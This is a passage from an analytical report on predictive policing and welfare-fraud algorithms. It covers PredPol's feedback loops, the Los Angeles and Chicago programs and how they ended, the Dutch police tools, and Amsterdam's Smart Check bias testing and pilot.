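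The company replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a reasonable defense of PredPol as sold, but the company also concedes by it that the same software would be harmful with different data, which a police force chooses.

To see how the loop works, suppose a force makes 1,000 patrols a month across two districts, and officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in district A and 11% in district B. The force splits its patrols evenly in the first month. Each month after that, it divides them in proportion to the crimes recorded the month before, and it records only the crimes that patrols find.

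| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would put 476 in A and 524 in B. The program reaches this split in the second month but then keeps shifting patrols to B. By then B has more records partly because it has slightly more crime and partly because more officers are looking for crime there, but the program treats the whole difference as a difference in crime. After two years, B has one-tenth more crime than A but gets almost ten times as many patrols.

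Ensign and colleagues proved that the same thing happens if the program keeps every record. With rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to B, but this can take a long time. If each district starts with 100 records, B has about 56% of the patrols after 20 months, compared with 87% in the version above, so a department could look at such a system for a year and see nothing alarming.

If the districts have equal crime, the loop preserves whatever imbalance the records showed at the start. Suppose district A has 60% of the records because police used to patrol it more. It then gets 60% of the patrols and produces 60% of the newly detected crimes, so the new data seem to confirm the old data.

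Residents also report crimes, and because those records do not depend on where patrols go, they weaken the loop considerably. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, when 52.4% would be right. For the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, the formula gives the busier one about 60%, when 56.7% would be right. The argument for a runaway loop therefore applies to crimes that police mostly find themselves, such as drug offenses, and much less to burglary or car theft.

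Those figures assume that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues admit is generous. When they simulated PredPol on a mixture of crimes reported by residents and crimes discovered by police, its forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

They also proposed discarding some of the crimes that patrols find before entering the data into the software. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the force drops 90% of the crimes found there on patrol, and if 10% go to another, it drops 10% of those found there. In the second month of the example, this leaves about 25 records in A and 27 in B, which again gives B 52.4% of the patrols, and the split stays there. In the simulations, PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around the right answer without any change to the program's code. A force worried about feedback therefore had an alternative to switching off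 the software, provided that it recorded how it learned of each crime.

### The Los Angeles experiment on arrests

The work on feedback loops relied on simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from actual patrols in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, PredPol's algorithm and a human analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map of a division, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

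*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, the first report on this experiment, found that the algorithm's boxes contained about twice as much crime as the analysts'. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm and 3.5% with the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's reduction was larger.

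The later study counted arrests. The figures for North Hollywood's algorithm days are adjusted because there were fewer of them.

| Division | Whole division, analyst days | Whole division, algorithm days | In the analyst's boxes | In the algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 102 | 208 |

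Total arrests in each division were about the same on algorithm days as on analyst days, but arrests inside the boxes were nearly twice as high on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm finding places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in Foothill. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, in the divisions or in the boxes.

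The result for the boxes is weaker than it sounds because it rests on few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of the 102 arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% of the 208 in the algorithm's. Chance could easily produce that gap, but reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 850 arrests under each condition, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Across the three divisions, officers arrested 82 Black people in the analysts' boxes and 182 in the algorithm's. A stop condition that limited the ethnic makeup of arrests would have let the program continue, while one that limited the number of arrests of Black people in targeted boxes might have halted it.

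Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only arrests, so they could not exclude a rise in stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. They could test whether the algorithm changed the pattern of arrests, but not whether the arrests were themselves biased. They limit the result to forecasts of burglary and car crime, and say that pessimism may be warranted about forecasts that cover discretionary offenses or use personal data.

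The comparison would not show whether the algorithm and the analysts both sent officers to the wrong places for the same historical reasons, because the analysts were also picking hot spots. It also could not rule out a slow feedback loop, since the algorithm's days and the analysts' days added to the same crime records.

Brantingham also co-created PredPol. In April 2019, UCLA graduate students asked the Los Angeles police commission to reject his research on the program for that reason, as Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reported. His role is a good reason to want a replication, but the study assigned the maps at random and the paper includes its counts, so readers can check the arithmetic.

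### Who lived in the boxes, and how often a crime followed

Independent researchers had few real forecasts to study until the news site Gizmodo found millions of them on an unsecured server. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million forecasts made between 2018 and January 2021 for 38 US cities and counties. They matched the forecasts to census block groups, which are clusters of blocks with 600 to 3,000 residents, and compared the most targeted 5% of block groups in each city or county with the whole city or county.

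In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. In 28, the least targeted block groups had a higher share of white residents. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software issued 12,187 forecasts in nearly two years for one block group of 1,810 people, or about 19 a day. The company said the police had set up too many daily shifts for some of that time, which produced extra forecasts.

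The pattern is weaker away from the extremes. The typical correlation between forecasts and the Black share of residents was 0.16, and 0.14 for the Latino share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Markup also could not establish what officers did with the forecasts. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, the arrest rate in targeted areas was the same on days with and without a forecast.

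PredPol's founders had seen a similar pattern in their own work. A 2018 study led by one of them estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The study included a modified algorithm that reduced the gap but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods." The company also did not share the study with its police customers.

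His answer is the company's strongest argument, because people in areas with a lot of burglary do need protection. But he treats every patrol as a benefit, while critics treat every patrol as a risk. Police forces could find out which view is closer to the truth by recording what happens on patrols, but hardly any did. The company had an estimate of the disparity and a way to reduce it, but had made no commitment to act on either.

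Two years later, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, The Markup checked the accuracy of 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February 25 to December 18, 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime, a box on the map and a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The software issued about 80 forecasts a day for a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day, so most forecasts had to be wrong.

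Patrols did not cause the low rate of correct predictions by deterring criminals, because The Markup excluded the 129 boxes that police cars had entered, and the department said it had never used the forecasts to direct officers. Counting unreported crimes might raise the rate to only about 1%, since Americans report a little under half of violent and property crimes. The Markup did not compare the software with an experienced officer using a map, so the figure does not show whether the software did better. The figure is still useful for setting a harm threshold, because an officer who treated a box as suspicious would have been misled more than 99 times in 100.

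Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, then dropped the software because hardly anyone used it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. Police departments that had never decided to stop forecasting changed products because their supplier had gone out of business.

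### How Los Angeles stopped

Residents and civil liberties groups criticized both programs at a public meeting in July 2018, and the Los Angeles police commission then ordered its inspector general to review them. The department suspended the chronic offender list in August, before the review was complete, but was already working on a revised version.

The Los Angeles inspector general's office published its findings in March 2019. The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points. Two of the eight areas the auditors visited did not use the point system, and five took suggestions from officers. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recent arrest for violence, and about half had none involving a gun. In its bulletins, one area told officers to stop the person pictured, although the approved wording included a warning that being on the list was not grounds for a stop.

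The auditors found less evidence of harm than critics expected. Almost 30% of the people on the list had no recorded police activity, and officers who looked for someone on it usually failed to find them. Only one misconduct complaint and one minor use of force seemed to stem from the program. But the department had not designed the database to track complaints or force, and for about half of all entries the auditors could not tell whether LASER had prompted the police activity. The low numbers may therefore be due as much to gaps in the records as to how the program worked.

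The benefits were just as hard to measure. Violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. About half of the recorded police time in the zones came from cars that were not in service, and three zones contained a police building, so parked cars counted as patrols. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded 3,877 hours of patrol in the boxes of the Devonshire area in 2018, while another recorded 901. The department's rule for ending an individual LASER zone was to review it after nine to 12 months and move it if crime had dropped. The rule was based only on crime, so no level of harm to residents would have triggered it.

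In April 2019, police chief Michel Moore ended the chronic offender list and said officers would return to tracking people on parole and those recently released from jail. He wrote in a memo that the department would not use programs that fail to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*. The principle is sensible, but he stated it after the list had been in use for eight years and gave no test for deciding when a program has failed.

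Moore kept PredPol. When Commissioner Dale Bonner asked him why the department would not "push the pause button" on place-based forecasting until someone had evaluated it, Moore answered that officers would be at a disadvantage without PredPol. The inspector general had just reported that nobody could draw firm conclusions about the program's effect on crime, so Moore was effectively asking critics to prove that it did not work. A stop condition written in advance would have settled whether the department or its critics had to prove their case.

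The department stopped using PredPol a year later, in April 2020. Moore cited the financial strain of the pandemic. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the program for years, disputed this and credited public pressure. The inspector general's report gives some reason to doubt Moore's explanation, because the department was getting the software for free in early 2019. Stopping could have saved money only by avoiding a new fee or by cutting spending on the related staff time and data systems. The reason matters because a department that stops to save money can resume when its finances improve.

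The department had told the inspector general that it would move to "precision policing," which combines detailed crime analysis with work in the neighborhoods. Analysts kept mapping hot spots, as Moore had said they should. No one has published a before-and-after comparison of stops, searches or arrests in the places that PredPol and LASER had marked, so it is unknown whether residents noticed that the programs had ended.

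### How Chicago stopped

Chicago's police withdrew their model on November 1, 2019. By then they had replaced the Strategic Subject List with a sixth version that sorted people into risk tiers. Federal grants totaling $3.8 million had paid for the work, and the last one expired on September 30. The police had no plan to keep the model running without the grant and had never obtained the algorithm from the university that ran it.

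Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, write that the program ended after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. The inspector general's review was under way when the department announced its decision in August 2019, but the advisory did not come out until five months later. The timing fits the end of the grant at least as well as it fits the criticism. The criticism alone might not have ended the program if the funding had continued.

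The advisory describes a police department that could not have applied a harm threshold even if one had existed. Scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, regardless of what people did during that time. The research organization RAND evaluated the first version of the scoring system, but the police were using the fifth by the time RAND published its evaluation. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. Every sworn officer could look up a score, and nobody monitored why they did so. Senior staff said that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office did, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received scores. One district commander believed that about 95% of people with a score belonged to gangs or associated with them, while police records listed 16% as confirmed gang members.

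After withdrawing the model, the department continued its warning visits and chose people for them in other ways. Under its rules, someone who has had such a visit may face harsher charges if arrested again, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that this could still apply to people selected without a score. The office recommended removing old scores from police databases, ending outside agencies' access and telling commanders that the program was over. It also wanted the police to check whether the replacement methods could accurately identify people at risk.

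A stop condition that names one product does not cover the next one police adopt. Chicago's police had meanwhile begun using another technology, ShotSpotter, in 2018. It uses microphones to detect gunfire and direct officers to it. Ziosi and Pruss describe investigations that found it inaccurate and linked it to more unconstitutional street searches in neighborhoods of color. The city announced that it would end that contract too, by September 2024.

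### Cities that banned or suspended forecasting

Santa Cruz, California, was one of PredPol's first customers. Its police chief suspended the software in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. New Orleans followed in December 2020, two years after its police had stopped working with the data company Palantir. Police in both cities had already stopped using the tools, so the bans kept them from starting again. Both bans are never-build stop conditions, which have the advantage that nobody has to measure anything to apply them.

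In December 2019, Pittsburgh paused a program, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, that forecast crime hot spots and sent patrols to them. In June 2020, mayor Bill Peduto said that the city had no plans to restart it, according to Route Fifty, a news site about state and local government. Peduto said he shared concerns that such programs could worsen racial inequities. The developers said their evaluation had found a 34% fall in serious violent crime in the hot spots, with only four arrests on the patrols. If that is right, Pittsburgh gave up a program that was doing some good with little visible harm. But the low arrest count does not resolve the critics' main complaints, which were about oversight and the failure to consult residents.

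Peduto suggested that hot spots might need a social worker more than a patrol car. The city did not answer Route Fifty's question about whether anything came of the idea. Newark, New Jersey, is an example of how such an approach can work. Researchers there mapped features of the landscape associated with violence and found that many assaults happened in vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organization used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Nancy La Vigne described how the same project put up lighting after residents discussed violence around corner stores, and said that some violent crimes then decreased. Her account is encouraging, though it is not a controlled trial. It suggests that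 much of the harm in crime forecasting depends on whom a city sends to the places it identifies.

Few American forces tested their tools before using them on the public. The law professor Elizabeth Joh told the same workshop that regulators weigh a drug's costs and benefits before anyone can buy it, but that police generally adopt technology without such an analysis.

### The Dutch police

The Dutch police had a person-based tool and a place-based one, both dating from 2015. The person-based tool, the Violence Risk Assessment Tool (RTI-G), estimated whether someone would become violent. The investigative news site Follow the Money found that until mid-2017 the tool consistently gave higher scores to people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds. The police said they had removed this bias, and the tool stayed in use for another six years.

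Dutch police stopped using an algorithm that predicted violent behaviour in August 2023, immediately after Follow the Money's reports on it. Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* quotes Marc Schuilenburg, a professor there who had read the tool's documentation. He found no adequate account of its data, risk factors or checks for bias, and no interim evaluation in about ten years. A high score could lead to preventive searches of a person and their car. A police spokesperson said there were doubts about whether the tool was useful, and that it was unclear whether officers were still using it. No count of the people harmed by the tool has appeared since, and the police could not produce one without knowing whether it was in use.

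The place-based tool, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided each police team's territory into squares of 125 by 125 meters. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, over a 12-week period the tool counted incidents of a given crime in or around each square and known suspects of that crime living nearby. A statistical model turned the counts into a probability that the crime would occur there soon. Staff combined the resulting map with other police information and advised the team where to patrol.

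The police began phasing out CAS on December 1, 2025. The reason listed in the register was a regular evaluation, and few people noticed until the newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly abandoned the system. Ismail El Abassi, a member of parliament for DENK, then asked the justice minister, David van Weel, ten questions. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published Van Weel's March 30 answers in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026).

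El Abassi asked whether CAS had lacked clear goals, measurable criteria for success and formal quality standards. Van Weel did not deny it, and said that the results of prevention are hard to measure, that CAS had helped several teams, and that its exact operational value was unclear. About 18 months earlier, the police had begun checking their algorithms against stricter legal, technical and ethical standards. The criteria drawn up for CAS no longer met those standards, and the police concluded that the benefits did not justify the effort of fixing the shortcomings.

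Of the endings described here, the withdrawal of CAS comes closest to the use of a stop condition. In an internal review, the police compared the tool with a standard, considered whether to repair or withdraw it, and chose to withdraw it without pressure from a scandal. But the standard was introduced about nine years after the tool, and it concerned the quality of the system rather than a level of harm. If the police had asked in 2015 what CAS would need to achieve by 2018 to justify its use, they might have withdrawn it much sooner.

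Van Weel said that the police had received no signals that discrimination had actually occurred, but he did not say that anyone had tested for it. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that none occurred, because residents who see more patrol cars have no way of knowing that the police sent them on the basis of a map. Amnesty International had warned that CAS could adopt and reinforce existing prejudices, and van Weel said that the police had adjusted the algorithm several times, partly because of such concerns. Asked whether he could rule out that neighborhoods with many residents of migrant background had received more attention, he replied that CAS was not a surveillance system, but that its results might have led to closer supervision of a neighborhood.

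He also described the data as crime reports from citizens and businesses and, until 2022, neighborhood statistics such as income and household makeup. He did not mention the known suspects that the Algorithm Register lists as an input. Crime reports come mainly from victims, but police decide whom to treat as a suspect. If they looked harder for suspects in some neighborhoods, the suspect counts would have carried that difference into the forecasts, much as discovered crimes do in the two-district example.

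Van Weel saw no need for restrictions beyond the European Union's AI Act, whose ban on predicting crime from personal profiles does not cover systems that score only places. He named no replacement for CAS, but teams could fall back on the other information they had always combined with its maps, including what neighborhood officers knew. Neither his answers nor the register includes figures for patrols, stops or crime in the marked squares before or after the system ended.

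## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The Dutch police used CAS for about nine years before introducing the standard it failed. The city of Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, before deciding whether to adopt it, and dropped it after a pilot of a few months.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. The payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, provided for *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The article is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the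 newspaper Trouw.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Officials were cautious because of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and a 2020 court ruling against SyRI, a national system for detecting fraud. Amsterdam had also used a cruder "Fraud Scorecard", which treated education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

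### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its basic form, the calculation is

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅), and score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are the 15 inputs, each f is the curve for one of them, and b is a constant. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to a z of about 0.24. Suppose that b is 0, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.4, several registered addresses add 0.2, the applicant's assets subtract 0.3 and the other inputs add nothing. Then z is 0.3, the score is 0.57, and the model flags the application. If the applicant had only one address and it added nothing, the score would be 0.52 and the model would not flag the application. Staff can see how much each input contributed, which is much harder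 with most machine-learning models.

The inputs included past benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that such records contain old biases, so if caseworkers used to make more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. The most detailed account of the model, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes two more weaknesses. The city admitted that the label the model had to predict, "investigation-worthy," was open to interpretation. More than half of the people in the training data had that label, whereas caseworkers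 flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. This mismatch probably explains much of what went wrong in the pilot.

### Advice and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an official advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

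openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarizes the council's reasons. Members considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications (their letter put fraud at around 3%), and they objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, which addressed the objections to particular inputs but not the objection to the project itself, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, the consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. If he was right, the consultation could improve the model but never have stopped it.

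### The first bias test

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the model on applications submitted between April 26, 2021, and March 28, 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged. The re-examination had no consequences for the applicants, so the test was a pre-deployment gate in the strict sense.

The city chose to measure fairness by what Lighthouse calls the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an agency has to check only the people it flagged. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag had made no mistake.

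Lighthouse calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and by the false positive rate they were 1.7 times as likely. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags on Dutch applicants wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants.

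The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy." The city's measure divides wrong flags by the whole group, so it makes the model look milder toward a group where fewer people lack that label. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant without the label would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant without it. The city's choice of measure was defensible but lenient, and even more lenient if past caseworkers had applied the label too readily to foreigners.

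The test also found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, Lighthouse found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

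Lighthouse compared applicants by citizenship. An applicant with migrant parents and only a Dutch passport counted as Dutch, so the figures could not reveal bias against this group, even though many parents in the childcare scandal were children of migrants.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. Among people labeled investigation-worthy, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people without the label, they did the reverse.

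Suppose the records cover 1,000 people from each group, and 400 of the Western nationals and 600 of the non-Western nationals have the label. A developer can weight the 400 by 1.25 and the 600 by 0.83, so that each group of labeled people counts as about 500. The remaining 600 Western nationals and 400 non-Western nationals get weights of 0.83 and 1.25, so they also count as about 500 each. In the weighted data, half of each nationality group has the label, and an input that only hints at nationality no longer helps the model predict it.

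On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

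Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, criticized the method in a letter to officials. He argued that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. For example, if a model wrongly flags 10% of Western applicants, 5% of non-Western men and 15% of non-Western women, the overall rates for Western and non-Western applicants can still be equal. Testing every combination of characteristics does not solve the problem, because the groups soon become too small for a reliable test.

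The city went ahead with the project, and in spring 2023 it said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. City council members heard about the project only in March, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

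### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot, but all fall between April and August 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation. A second employee investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. These checks would have caught some of the wrong flags, but unlike in the earlier test, an error could now lead to an investigation of an applicant.

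| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as often | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost no gap | Men, as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors. Lighthouse could not say why the bias had reversed.

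The model also failed at its main goal, which was to reduce investigations. It increased them, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation than one flagged under the old process. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, and a rough calculation supports this. If a model is trained on data in which half the people have the label, but only 7% of real applicants deserve it and nothing else differs, an applicant who scores 56% has a true chance of about 9%. A higher cut-off would easily have fixed this, as Lighthouse notes, whereas the bias had no simple fix.

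### Was the bias analysis inconclusive?

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that in real use the model wrongly labeled certain groups as potential fraud risks at a disproportionate rate. But according to the city's project page, the evaluators could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

Both accounts are based on the same records. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse acknowledges that it had to trust those totals. It also found that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

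Lighthouse describes what happened to the people in the pilot, while the city asked whether the model would discriminate if it stayed in use. The answers can differ because the pilot had so few cases. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot out of six. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 3,200 people of each sex. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be barely statistically significant. Lighthouse gives no margin of error for its 22%. "Inconclusive" is therefore a reasonable description of the evidence, but it does not mean that the model was fair.

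The two accounts are harder to reconcile on performance. According to the project page, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, and the number of false positives fell. But if investigations rose and their success rate barely changed, the number of false positives must have risen too. The *proportion* of false positives may have fallen slightly, which was one of the pilot's goals, and the page may have mistakenly reported this as a fall in their number. Lighthouse's account is more convincing here because Lighthouse explains how it reached its result.

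The pilot's design made these disputes hard to settle. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with the caseworkers' on the same applications. The city could have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, as the Los Angeles police assigned their two kinds of map at random.

### The decision to stop

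In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. Council members examined the evaluation in early 2024 and agreed with him on April 17. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in the fall of 2024, which conflicts with both the city's account and Lighthouse's own analysis. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the end of the model's use, so the city did not expose any more applicants to it during the months of deliberation.

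The city had set some of the criteria before the pilot. It had chosen its measure of fairness and tested its caseworkers for comparison. It had four goals: to detect more unlawful applications, lower the proportion of false positives, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. The pilot had an end date, and the caseworkers were available as a fallback. All of the police forces had much less in place when they started forecasting crime.

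In its public descriptions of the pilot, the city did not say how large a gap between groups would end the project, how many applications it needed to judge this, or what would happen if the evidence was unclear. In the register, it promised only to decide afterward whether the new way of working was better for residents.

Groot Wassink filled that gap after seeing the results. According to the project page, he stopped because the city could not meet "with certainty" the condition that the model must not discriminate unintentionally. He later told the council that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify," and that other parties would have been right to criticize him. De Koning's team agreed that they could not definitely rule out discrimination, but did not consider this a reason to give up and wanted about 12 more months of testing.

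Putting the burden of proof on the model was reasonable, because an investigation can harm someone who depends on welfare. But no pilot can meet a standard of certainty, since a sample can never prove that two rates are exactly equal, and caseworkers would fail that standard too. The city could instead have required the data to rule out a gap above, say, 25%. It could then have quickly calculated that 1,600 applications were probably too few.

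### Did the gate work?

On a favorable reading, the city did what critics of government algorithms ask for. It tested the model, disclosed the code to journalists, tried the model on a limited number of people and stopped before using it routinely. De Koning said the city had set out to see whether the model would work, without assuming that it would.

The other reading is that Amsterdam spent more than four years reaching an answer it could have had in March 2022, when the Participation Council told it to stop. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how the city could have used the money to hire people for personal contact with residents. Bodaar now rules out any use of AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

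The objection to the cost is the weaker part of this criticism. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year were realistic, the model would have recovered its cost in less than three months, so spending the money to find out whether it worked was a sensible risk.

The criticism that the result was foreseeable is stronger. None of the critics appears to have predicted that the model would wrongly flag Dutch people and women, or that it would increase investigations. But de Zwart had warned that some unfairness would remain and be hard to detect, and the alderman stopped the pilot for essentially that reason. The pilot was unnecessary if the city was going to insist on certainty, but worth running if it only wanted to do better than its caseworkers. Even for that purpose, it was too small and lacked the comparison needed to show whether the model was an improvement.

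Some critics would reject both standards. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urged agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Under such a ban, Amsterdam would never have built Smart Check. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that reviews government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check did not use gender but still produced a gap between men and women.

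### Back to the caseworkers

After the pilot, caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Because of this, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision." Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

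A partial answer to Chen's question is that a city introducing a new system chooses to impose that system's errors on people, and one model can apply the same error to every applicant. These are reasons to be stricter with the model, but they do not justify leaving a known bias among caseworkers uncorrected.

In 2024, Groot Wassink's office drafted a letter to the city council explaining how the city handled bias in welfare decisions (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). The office wrote that a second employee checks every decision on an application, and conceded that the city cannot prevent bias because everyone has it. A second check may catch a wrong refusal, but by then the applicant has already been investigated. An earlier draft contained a note about possibly citing an analysis made after the Smart Check pilot, but the later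 draft does not mention it.

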